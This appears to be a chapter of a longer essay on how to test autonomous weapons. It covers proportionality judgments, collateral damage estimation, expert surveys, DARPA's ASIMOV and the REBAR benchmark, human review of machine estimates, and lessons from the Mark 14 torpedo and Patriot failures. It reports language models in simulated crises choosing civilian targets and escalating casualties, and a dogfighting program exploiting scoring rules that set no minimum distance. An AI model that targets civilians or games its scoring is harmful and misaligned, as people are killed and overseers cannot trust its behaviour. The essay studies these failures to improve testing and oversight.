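The words "expected" and "anticipated" refer to what the attacker could know beforehand. Suppose a house next to a target is usually empty at night, so a strike has a 90 percent chance of killing nobody and a 10 percent chance of killing 20 visitors asleep there. The expected number of deaths is two. If the strike does kill 20 people, that doesn't show that the decision was unlawful. An attack expected to kill 200 civilians for a trivial gain is still unlawful if the bomb fails to explode.

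A tester therefore can't judge a single decision by counting the dead, but can still detect bad estimates from many outcomes. In 100 independent strikes like the one above, about ten should kill 20 people each, and the total should lie between roughly 80 and 320 in 95 percent of cases. A total of 600 would be strong evidence that the army underestimates the risk.

People may find it hard to ignore an outcome once they know it. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, point out that investigators must consider only the information available at the time of the decision. They designed an experiment to test whether lay people, legal experts and people with field experience are prone to bias when judging such decisions. Whatever the size of the effect, testers can easily guard against it. When they ask lawyers to label past attacks as proportionate or excessive, they should leave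 the actual number of deaths out of the file.

### Estimating civilian deaths

Before many planned strikes, staff officers carry out a *collateral damage estimation*, a forecast of the harm to civilians and their property. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Analysts confirm the target and its exact position.
2. They choose a weapon and mark the area in which its blast and fragments could kill, with a margin for a miss.
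3. They list the buildings and open spaces in that area and check them against a list of protected sites, such as hospitals.
4. They estimate how many civilians will be in each place at the planned time.
5. They multiply each number by the share of those people the weapon would probably kill, which depends on the distance and the type of building.
6. They add up the results. If the total is too high, they change the weapon, the fuze, the direction of attack or the time, and repeat the calculation.

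The next table applies this to an invented attack on a command post.

| Place | People at 3 a.m. | People at noon | Share killed | Deaths at 3 a.m. | Deaths at noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block | 40 | 15 | 20% | 8 | 3 |
| Market | 0 | 60 | 10% | 0 | 6 |
| Street | 2 | 10 | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| Total | | | | 9 | 14 |

Every number in this table has a correct value, at least in principle, so testers can check the method that produced it. They can test the estimates of people present without attacking anything, by having the system estimate the occupants of 200 buildings and comparing its figures with a careful count. The share killed is harder to measure, but engineers can estimate it by detonating weapons near instrumented mock buildings.

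The system should also report the uncertainty of its estimates. If it gives a range for each of the 200 buildings, and 90 percent of the ranges are supposed to contain the true number, about 180 should. If only 150 do, the system understates the uncertainty. Errors in the separate steps multiply. If the estimates of the number of people and the share killed are both half the true values, the attack will kill four times as many people as forecast.

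A learned function could take over step 4 by counting people in drone video. But the video wouldn't show people indoors, so a model trained on visible people may count no one at 3 a.m. and miss the 40 people sleeping in the apartment block. Testers would need counts from inside the buildings to detect this error.

The choice of weapon in step 6 is testable as well. A requirement could state that, among available weapons with at least a 90 percent chance of destroying the target, the system shall choose the one with the lowest expected number of civilian deaths. The system would then have to choose a bomb with a 92 percent chance and three expected deaths over one with a 95 percent chance and nine. The requirement would not determine whether three deaths are too many.

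### A commander's casualty limit

Armed forces have used numerical limits to decide who must approve a strike. A commander might order that any attack estimated to kill more than ten civilians needs a general's approval. This is easy to turn into a requirement for a weapon, because the oracle only has to compare the estimate with the limit. The attack at 3 a.m. is within the limit, but the attack at noon would need a general's approval. In a simulator, testers know how many people are in each building, so they can also check whether the estimate is right.

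But such a limit differs from the legal rule because it does not depend on the military advantage. A strike that kills nine civilians to destroy one parked supply lorry would meet the limit, although most people would probably call it excessive. A strike on a headquarters that kills 11 civilians would exceed the limit but might be lawful.

The limit also counts only deaths and weights them equally. The legal rule includes injuries and property damage, and Provost and Wijenayake argue that expected harm to a child must weigh more than the same harm to an adult. On their view, two attacks with nine expected deaths each could differ legally if one was next to a barracks kitchen with civilian staff and the other was next to a kindergarten.

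In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, and compared the models' tolerance for harm by the simulated civilian casualties of the attacks they chose. Average casualties were 17.6 for Gemini and 28.4 for LLaMA. Across the models, the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These averages do not show that the later attacks were disproportionate, because the targets may also have become more important as the crisis went on. Drinkall does not claim to have objectively correct answers to compare the models' choices with. The clearer finding is that all three models sometimes chose civilian targets, which is unlawful whatever the number of casualties. The study used older general-purpose models, so its figures are weak evidence about newer models or systems adapted for military use.

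### How experts judged two attacks

If experts agreed on how much harm is excessive, testers could use their answers as an oracle. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, European Journal of International Law, 2020) tested whether they agree. The sample was 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 members of the American public.

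Each participant read about two possible attacks in the same fictional war, in which one country was defending itself against an unjustified invasion. One target was the enemy's main headquarters, whose destruction would have considerable strategic value. The other was a fairly small air base, one of three. Both were close to densely populated areas. The descriptions stated that any other way to gain the same advantage would cause at least as much harm, so that participants would judge only whether the harm was excessive.

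Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said yes could then answer that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, permissible almost regardless of how many died, or permissible up to a number of deaths they named. They could also say they had no reasoned answer. The researchers told some participants that the attack would kill about 30 civilians, to see whether a number in the text influenced the answers. They also varied the order of the two attacks and whether each had already taken place.

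The academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. They therefore seemed to understand the rule. But an earlier report on the experiment, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), shows that the numbers they named varied widely.

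| Group | Headquarters: median limit (middle half of answers) | Air base: median limit (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

For the headquarters, the middle half of the academics' answers spans 450 deaths, or 3.6 times their median. The middle half of the public's answers spans 90 deaths, or 1.9 times their median. By this measure, the experts disagreed among themselves more than the public did.

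Respondents' backgrounds explained some of the variation. American academics and officers named higher numbers than the others and disagreed more among themselves. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones. But even within these national groups, the range of the middle half of the answers was always larger than the median answer. Combat experience and academic field made no real difference.

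Only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers named a limit for the headquarters, so the table describes a minority of each group. The experiment's evidence of bias is also weak, and much less clear than the spread of answers. The researchers reported that the number 30 influenced academics and the public but not officers, yet none of the effects they measured for irrelevant details is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

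An earlier study also suggests that experts understand proportionality. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about military action against terrorism and found that experts responded to the considerations that matter for proportionality. A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that the disagreement found in the 2020 experiment casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides.

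### An accurate estimate and a disputed attack

An accurate estimate of civilian deaths can do little to settle whether an attack is proportionate. Suppose the army estimates that attacking the air base will kill 30 civilians, and the attack kills exactly 30. Every building held as many people as the system predicted, and the bomb did what the engineers expected.

Of the officers who named a limit, at least a quarter set it at 20 or lower and so would call this attack unlawful, while at least half set it at 50 or higher and would call it lawful. A better sensor or blast model would not reduce this disagreement, because both groups already agree on the number of deaths.

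They may disagree about the advantage, however. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who commented on the experiment in the 2019 report, suggests this as one of three causes, along with the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions. The difference matters for testing. Imagine that participants measure the value of destroying the air base by the lives it would save on their own side:

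| Officer | Lives saved, in the officer's estimate | Civilian deaths allowed per life saved | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| B | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| D | 100 | 1 | 100 |

A and B disagree about a fact, and intelligence on how many attacks the base launches could resolve their disagreement. C and D agree on the facts but weigh lives differently, which no further information would change. The experiment can't separate the two kinds of disagreement because it described the military value only in general terms. Repeating it with the same forecast of lives saved for everyone would show how much of the spread comes from values.

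Even that forecast would leave out other kinds of advantage, such as the capture of a bridge. Lawyers also debate how the safety of an army's own soldiers should count in the comparison, and an ICRC expert meeting devoted a session to the question. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the experimenters, described the missing element to the Israel Democracy Institute as a coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths, and said that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

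### One right answer or an acceptable range

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Daniel Statman write in the 2019 report that experts reliably recognise harm that is clearly excessive or clearly small compared with the military gain. They add that the treaty's drafters may have had only extreme cases in mind when they chose the word "excessive". It therefore goes too far to conclude that no correct answer exists and so no oracle can.

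A tester could therefore build an oracle with three verdicts. Using the middle half of the officers' answers, it might look like this:

| Target | Permissible | No verdict | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air base | Up to 20 deaths | 21 to 100 | More than 100 |
| Headquarters | Up to 30 deaths | 31 to 200 | More than 200 |

At least three-quarters of the officers who named a limit would agree with each verdict in the outer columns, so these verdicts form a partial oracle. A system that approves an attack on the air base with 500 expected deaths fails the test.

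For attacks in the middle column, it is better to require that the system refer them to a person than to accept any output because some experts would defend it. If any output were acceptable, a developer could set the system to approve every attack on a small air base with up to 100 expected deaths, twice the officers' median, and it would pass. The disadvantage of referral is that a person may have to review many attacks. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan believe that the harm expected from most attacks lies between the extremes.

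The limits also depend on which experts are chosen. A panel of American officers would probably produce higher limits than a panel of Israeli ones, and experts who agree can all be wrong. Court decisions can't currently replace expert panels. Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who commented on the experiment, notes that in the few international convictions for disproportionate attacks, the accused had also failed to take precautions, so no court had convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. Kremnitzer suggests mock trials with experienced commanders, prosecutors, defenders and judges to make up for the lack of case law. The verdicts could also serve as labelled test cases if they showed that the panels agree.

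Metamorphic relations can test the middle column without labels. Two are fairly uncontroversial:

- If expected civilian harm rises and everything else stays the same, the system must not switch from rejecting an attack to approving it.
- If the military advantage rises and everything else stays the same, the system must not switch from approving an attack to rejecting it.

The experimenters applied a similar check to people by comparing the limits for the headquarters and the air base. A third relation would require that the order of two cases not affect the system's answers. These tests can expose an inconsistent system, but a system that allows 10,000 deaths for an air base and 20,000 for a headquarters passes all three.

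### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The largest public attempt to measure such judgements is a DARPA programme. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asked for benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous weapon performs in it. The programme does not develop weapons, and was planned as two 12-month phases.

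DARPA wanted contractors to break the decision to attack into stages and measure each separately. Its examples follow the targeting process:

| Stage | What testers could observe |
|---|---|
| Sensing the target | Search, detection, identification |
| Understanding the surroundings | Nearby people and property, weather, areas closed to attack |
| Deciding whether to attack | Collateral damage estimate, proportional force, other available choices, ability to disengage |

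To observe these stages, testers need access to the system's intermediate results through what DARPA calls test ports. These are useful even for a weapon that makes no ethical judgements. If a drone attacks a tank beside a bus, the intermediate results could show whether it failed to detect the bus, detected it but underestimated the deaths, or estimated them correctly and attacked anyway. The first two are errors of fact that engineers can correct.

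The contractors also have to build simulators that generate many versions of a scenario and make it gradually harder, for instance by adding enemy deception or changing the rules of engagement. DARPA set two main targets for the benchmarks. *Coverage*, the share of scenarios that a benchmark can assess, was to reach 80 percent in the first phase and 95 percent in the second. *Repeatability* was to rise from 68 to 95 percent.

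The second target, repeatability, is ambiguous because DARPA's example and the formal definition measure different things. In the example, 30 of 50 slightly different scenarios receive the same score, so repeatability is 60 percent. By that count, a benchmark that gave every weapon the same score would be perfectly repeatable. The formal definition counts how often the benchmark returns the "correct level", which avoids this problem but requires someone to know the correct level. DARPA also hopes for an ethical version of the confusion matrix, with ethical false positives and false negatives. That matrix would need agreed labels, which don't exist for attacks in the middle column above because the experts disagreed about them.

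DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors in December of that year, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. Its programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." A researcher in the Australian university's joint team with Arizona State University was more optimistic. She or he, named only as Baker in the excerpted account, 

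ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) called the project a "sea change" because international debate had stayed general until then. DARPA's web page *ASIMOV* describes the programme's aims but gives no results.

### REBAR's scale of ethical difficulty

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a team that includes Kitware staff, shows what such a measurement can look like. It starts from the same five Pentagon principles as ASIMOV and breaks them into 135 observable behaviours. A user describes a mission in ordinary language, a language model converts the description into settings for a simulator, and another program generates thousands of variations. In the demonstration, a small drone searched an area for objects such as a mobile radar and reported them.

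Each behaviour has a difficulty from 0 to 100. For detecting vehicles, the example scale depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. A flight is only as difficult as its easiest factor, so thick fog on a dry day counts as easy. This is cautious because it prevents a drone from earning a high score for one hard condition among several easy ones.

REBAR combines the scores less cautiously. In an example from the paper, a system attempts three behaviours with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it succeeds at all three, its score is the lowest difficulty, 30, with a confidence of 100 percent. If it fails only the easiest, REBAR leaves that behaviour out, so the score rises to 50 and the confidence falls to 67 percent. A buyer who looked only at the score would prefer a system that failed the easiest behaviour to one that succeeded at all three. A requirement based on REBAR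 therefore has to set a minimum for both the score and the confidence.

The example scale measures how hard it is to see a vehicle, not how hard it is to decide whether to attack it. A tank beside a school at noon in clear weather is easy to see, though the decision to attack it may be hard. REBAR can also vary the number of bystanders, and users can write their own scales. But to write a scale for proportionality, a user would have to choose whether 30 expected deaths at a small air base rate a 40 or a 90, which means making the comparison on which the officers disagreed.

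### Leaving the comparison to people

An army can instead let machines estimate the harm and have people decide whether it is excessive. A commander may know things that no sensor shows, such as that the headquarters will move tomorrow, and can answer for the decision. But if officers like those in the experiment decide, the protection of civilians depends partly on who is on duty. A machine would apply the same standard every time, though a wrong standard would then affect every attack.

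Cohen responds to the disagreement by judging the process instead of the number. He lists five duties: to gather the available intelligence, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians where possible, leave the decision to the person who knows most about the likely effects, and investigate afterwards. Testers can check most of these from records. But a commander could carry out every duty and still approve an attack that most people would call excessive, so the process can't fully replace the comparison.

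Under US policy, the people who command and operate an autonomous weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force. The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that this phrase must become a testable hypothesis. Which weapons the policy covers is also open to argument. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted standard for deciding whether a system is a fully autonomous weapon, and that autonomy is generally seen as a matter of degree.

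One testable hypothesis is that officers notice when the machine's estimate is wrong. An invented requirement might read:

> In a simulator, 30 qualified officers shall each review ten proposed attacks, with at least two minutes for each. In two of the ten, the system's estimate shall leave out an occupied building that is visible on the display. The officers shall stop or question at least 90 percent of these attacks. They shall approve at least 90 percent of the attacks on isolated military targets with no civilians nearby.

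The test includes 60 faulty estimates, so a measured rate of 90 percent would be uncertain by about eight points either way, and by more if some officers are consistently careless. Testers could repeat the test with ten seconds per attack to find out how much time officers need to make a judgement. They would learn whether officers pay attention and can correct the machine, but not whether their limits are right.

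The weapon's requirement can then be much simpler. Before launch, a commander decides how many civilian deaths the destruction of a particular target could justify and enters that number as a limit for the mission. The weapon only has to keep updating its estimate of civilian deaths and break off the attack if the estimate exceeds the limit. This also helps the commander meet the treaty's duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be disproportionate. Testers can drive a bus full of dummies up to the target 20 seconds before impact and check whether the weapon breaks off the attack.

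## Which lessons from older weapons tests still hold

Armed forces fielded weapons with undetected faults long before machine learning. The Mark 14 torpedo of the Second World War and the Patriot battery that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 help to show which difficulties with learned functions are new. Four questions apply to any such failure, old or new: whether anyone had stated the correct behaviour, whether testers could recognise the error, whether engineers could locate the fault, and whether the repair left everything else unchanged.

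### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's newest submarine torpedo when the country entered World War II. It ran about 10 feet deeper than crews set it to run and often passed under its target. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, gives the causes. Engineers had moved the depth control towards the tail and mounted it at a slight angle, so it did not respond properly to depth. The Bureau had also raised the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds, which overloaded the nose.

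The Navy's tests missed the torpedo's depth error for years. A recorder in the torpedo calculated depth from water pressure, but it was in the wrong place, as was the depth control, so their errors matched. The practice heads, which made torpedoes float for recovery, no longer behaved like the heavier warheads. Crews set practice shots to pass under the target, and nobody checked how far under they went. In 1938, half of one destroyer command's torpedoes malfunctioned in an exercise off California, and many came up with mud on their heads from the bottom, 90 feet down. The Bureau's investigator paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

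In June 1942, at Albany in Australia, the submarine *Skipjack* fired a torpedo set for 10 feet at a fishing net 850 yards away. It cut the net at 25 feet, according to *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, from the Council of American Ambassadors. The Bureau rejected the result because it doubted that the test torpedoes were correctly balanced. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines there, had the practice head modified and repeated the test. An article from the Naval Submarine League reports that the torpedoes ran too deep again, this time by 11 feet, and that the Bureau confirmed an error of 10 feet on 1 August. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) notes that the Pacific Fleet's submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes with little success by the time of the net tests.

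### The Patriot's criteria for a missile

On 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to its friend-or-foe signal. The criteria were "very broad" because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower, to match the known threat from Iraq. It listed the criteria among several contributory factors, which included a fault in the Tornado's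 friend-or-foe equipment.

The Tornado met all the criteria, so a tester who used them as the oracle would have marked the classification correct. The mistake was in a human-written rule, and no machine learning was involved.

Another Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, but broad criteria do not explain that case. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who led a study of both incidents, attributes the shootdown to a false track caused by radar interference.

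Flight trials would have been a poor way to find such errors. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the war. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500, though many of those flights presumably never came near a Patriot. Showing a lower rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 61,400 flights without a mistake. But the Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for returning to its base, so engineers could in principle have compared those procedures with the written criteria and seen that an aircraft with broken friend-or-foe equipment might pass for a missile.

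### Old and new failures compared

| Failure | Was correct behaviour stated? | Could testers recognise the error? | Could engineers locate the fault? | Did the repair stay local? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 runs too deep | Yes, as a depth setting | Yes, with a net | Yes, in the depth control and the heavier head | Yes, but it exposed other faults |
| Patriot takes a Tornado for a missile | Yes, but the written criteria did not match the intention | Yes, if they knew what was flying | Yes, for the criteria | It could, because engineers can trace a changed criterion |
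| Radar recogniser uses the ground as a clue | Only through labelled examples | Yes, with the same vehicles on different ground | In the data, but not in particular parameters | Not reliably, if the repair is retraining |
| Recogniser calls a tractor a tank | Only if a requirement covers unknown objects | Yes, if someone tests a tractor | Partly, in the list of classes | Not reliably, if the repair is retraining |
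| Dogfighting program nearly hits its opponent | No, the scoring rules set no minimum distance | Yes, by measuring the distance | Yes, in the scoring rules | Yes with a separate monitor, not reliably with retraining |

The answers for the Mark 14 also apply to the Patriot's 1991 clock error, except that nobody had set a limit for such a long run. The misclassified Tornado is a harder case because the army meant to shoot at missiles and not at friendly aircraft, but the Patriot's criteria covered more than missiles. Training a recogniser can leave the same gap between what the army wants and what it gets, but engineers cannot read the recogniser's criteria as they can the Patriot's.

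This also makes repairs easier to check. Suppose one criterion accepts speeds from 200 to 900 metres a second, and engineers raise the lower limit to 300. Only objects flying at 200 to 300 metres a second can be classified differently. Some of those might be slow missiles that the Patriot now misses, so testers can focus on that range.

A local repair may still not make the weapon safe. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes an operational test of software that the Army developed to correct the problems of 2003. Simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Hawley's examples are lost or wrongly matched tracks and broken network links, so narrower criteria would not have prevented them all.

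### Realistic conditions

The Mark 14 also had a magnetic exploder, which was supposed to set off the charge under a ship's hull. The Navy used it to sink an old submarine in May 1926 and never repeated such a test before the war. The Navy ran most of its other trials at one magnetic latitude, although the exploder relied on the earth's magnetic field, which varies from place to place. After the exploder failed in service, the head of the Bureau ordered that no torpedo device become standard without a test as close as possible to battle conditions.

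The same rule makes sense for a recogniser but is harder to follow. Engineers knew that weight, balance and speed affect a torpedo's depth, so they could have made the practice head match the warhead. Nobody has a complete list of the details that affect a recogniser's output, and the ground under the vehicle may be one of them.

Machine-learned functions also need more trials. The Mark 14 torpedo's depth error was repeated from one torpedo to the next, so a few shots were enough to reveal it. A recogniser's rarer failures can take hundreds of trials to find, possibly hundreds in each condition.

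### Independent testers

The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, developed, built and tested torpedoes. When its depth recorder disagreed with occasional test firings through nets, officials believed the recorder because nets do not hang straight in a current. Lockwood's submariners had no attachment to the recorder, but they also had a stake in the results because the Bureau had blamed them for the misses.

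The two sides also disagreed about how often torpedoes exploded early. Submariners estimated about 10 percent, while the Bureau's analysis of combat reports gave no more than 2 percent. Neither figure is certain, because an early explosion could look like a hit through a periscope.

Testing a learned function requires independent data as well as independent people. Otherwise the test labels can contain the same mistakes that the recogniser makes, just as the Mark 14's recorder had the same error as its depth control. Testers also have to keep adding newly labelled images, which takes time and money, whereas Lockwood could have kept using nets indefinitely.

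### Trials of the whole weapon

The Mark 14 torpedo's faults hid one another. Suppose that 80 out of 100 well-aimed torpedoes pass too far under the ship to set off the exploder, and that one in ten of the rest explodes early. The crews see two early explosions. Once engineers correct the depth, the crews see ten early explosions with the same exploder.

In the Pacific, too, working around one torpedo fault revealed another. Once crews allowed for the depth error, they noticed torpedoes exploding early. When the Navy switched off the magnetic feature in 1943, it became clear how many torpedoes hit a ship without exploding. The Naval Submarine League reports that testers then dropped ten dummy warheads 90 feet onto a steel plate, and seven exploders failed. Even ten drops are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that more than a third of exploders would fail on such an impact.

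The whole Patriot weapon included its crew. Hawley found that operational tests before the war had shown the system misclassifying tracks. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board added that links to other air defence systems were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone".

Crews need to know when a weapon's learned function is likely to be wrong, and retraining the function can change that. An army may therefore have to train the crew again and repeat the trial for each new version. It should also involve crews before final testing. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, argues that accidents are more likely if operators first give feedback in final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends placing operators with developers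 early in a programme.

### An active opponent

The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance kept its magnetic torpedo exploder secret from the fleet until 1941 because it feared that enemies would develop countermeasures. Britain, Germany and Italy already had magnetic exploders, so the secrecy mainly prevented American crews from finding the defects. An army that hides its target recogniser's weaknesses from its own units would risk preventing them from finding defects too.

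Testers still have to consider what an enemy might do. A navy could try to defeat a magnetic exploder by changing its ships' magnetic fields, a countermeasure that engineers could predict from physics. An enemy can try to fool a recogniser with nets, decoys, paint or small patterns, and the most effective pattern may look meaningless to a person. Retraining may stop one trick from working and make another possible, so testers have to search for tricks again each time the recogniser is retrained.

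This search can go undone when responsibility is split between departments. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a security team that looks only for familiar software weaknesses, while a safety board checks that a robot's machinery is reliable. Neither finds out that altered sensor data can make the robot move dangerously. CNAS suggests that the Pentagon provide shared simulators, possibly including models of enemy threats. This would reduce the cost for each programme, but if every programme tests against the same simulated enemy, all of them could overlook the same trick.

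### How much is new

Learned functions make errors that engineers cannot trace to a defect, though tracing errors was often hard before, too. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) notes that interlinked parts make causes difficult to determine, and the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish exactly what went wrong with the Patriots. But the Mark 14 had a misplaced depth control that could be found, whereas a network may have no single faulty part to find, even with complete records and plenty of time.

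Submariners could also correct the Mark 14 torpedo's depth error before anyone knew its cause, by setting the torpedo to run 10 feet shallower. That worked because the error was roughly constant. A recogniser's errors vary from image to image, so usually no single adjustment can correct them. The claim that this problem is new is therefore largely justified.

Confident answers about unknown classes are mostly an old problem, because a written rule also accepts any object that satisfies it, including those nobody considered when writing it. Hawley calls the Patriot's automatic engagement logic "brittle" because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, yet the crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an incoming missile. A neural network adds a percentage that looks like a measurement. It is also harder to predict which objects the network will accept, because nobody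 can read its limits the way they can read a range of speeds in a written rule.

Changes to older weapons could also invalidate earlier test results. In the late 1930s, Newport tested the exploder's firing pin and strengthened its spring. Faster torpedoes then hit harder, which increased the friction on the pin and cancelled the improvement, but nobody noticed until the war. An engineer who considered the higher speed could have seen that the impact tests needed repeating. After a model is retrained, testers have no comparable way to tell which results still hold, so it is harder to limit what they retest.

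Disputes about the right answer are not new either. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public argument about the Patriot's record in 1991, which involved two official Army studies and an analysis by two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The missiles had already flown, so the outcome of that argument could not change how they performed. With a machine-learned function, a disputed label can affect both the weapon's behaviour and its score. For example, if analysts disagree about whether a burnt-out vehicle counts as a tank, the label they choose may go into both the training data and the test set.

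### The sceptic's case

A sceptic could accept these differences and still call them old problems made larger. In both older cases, the armed forces had warnings before the war. One was the muddy torpedoes of 1938. In 1939, a physicist also found four causes of early explosions and reported that Newport's engineers were not using proper tests. Exercises had shown that the friend-or-foe system performed poorly, and operational tests had shown that the Patriot misclassified tracks. Better test methods do not help if officials disregard the results. Hawley, who warned the Army about the Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, objects to the idea that experience with older automation does not apply to newer systems.

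The sceptic could also question the Department of Defense guidebook's statement that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Such testing was hardly feasible for the Patriot either, since no army could fly 61,400 aircraft past its batteries as a test.

The sceptic is right about organisations, since an army that explains away mud on a torpedo could also explain away a recogniser's poor results in snow. The argument is weaker for repairs. Once the Navy accepted that the Mark 14 ran deep, it could measure the error and correct for it, and engineers can narrow a written criterion. An army that accepts that its recogniser fails in snow must still collect data, retrain the model and find out what else the retraining changed. In a war that lasts only weeks, the time these extra steps take can decide whether the weapon is usable.

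### Assurance cases

If a single pass gives too little information about such a weapon, testers can report their findings as an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for certification that shows before a contract award where a system can be trusted and when it will probably fail. An assurance case can provide this information.

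Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work for the Department of Defense, propose a process built around such arguments. The main claim is that a system will do its job within a defined scope, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The developers plan how to support this claim, gather the evidence, and keep checking after the system enters service. The claim rules out only unacceptable risks because no system is free of risk, and someone has to accept what remains.

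For an invented drone that hunts tanks, part of the assurance case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The drone attacks fewer than 1 percent of the ambulances it meets. | 299 varied cases without a mistake | Daylight and no snow; needs new evidence if the model or camera changes |
| It detects at least 95 percent of tanks. | Trials scored against a range log | Tanks without camouflage nets; needs new evidence if the model or camera changes |
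| It never releases a weapon outside the marked area. | Inspection of hand-written code, and flight trials | Needs a correct position; needs new evidence if the code changes |

A commander can see from this table that nobody has shown how the drone treats ambulances in snow. If the contractor retrains the recogniser, the first two claims need new evidence, but the third does not, as long as its code is separate and unchanged.

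An assurance case can also expose a hidden assumption. In one for the Mark 14, the evidence that the torpedo ran at its set depth would have been Newport's logs. The case should then have listed the depth recorder's accuracy as an assumption, and a reviewer could have asked for evidence of it.

But the same document could have made the fault easier to dismiss. Its writers could have cited hundreds of logs and rejected the net firings by pointing out, correctly, that nets hang crooked. The main criticism of assurance cases is that they can be used to rationalise a decision already made. The people who write them often work for the programme seeking approval, so they have a reason to look for favourable evidence and explain away the rest. The definition does little to prevent this, because it requires an argument that a claim is true, not an attempt to prove it false.

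Hawley describes similar behaviour in an ordinary request to release the new Patriot software after its test. The request contained the usual assurances that "all is well with the system" and little about the problems with training and crew performance that the test had clearly shown.

Kapusta and colleagues want everyone from testers to senior officials to see how the evidence supports each claim. This helps only if the evidence is complete. An army could require those seeking approval to list every test, including failures, and pay a separate team to argue against approval. It could also decide in advance which result would withdraw a claim. For the claim that the weapon attacks ambulances in fewer than 1 percent of trials, that result might be four or more attacks in 100 later trials, which would happen less than 2 percent of the time if the claim were true. A commander could reasonably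 suspend the weapon after the first attack.
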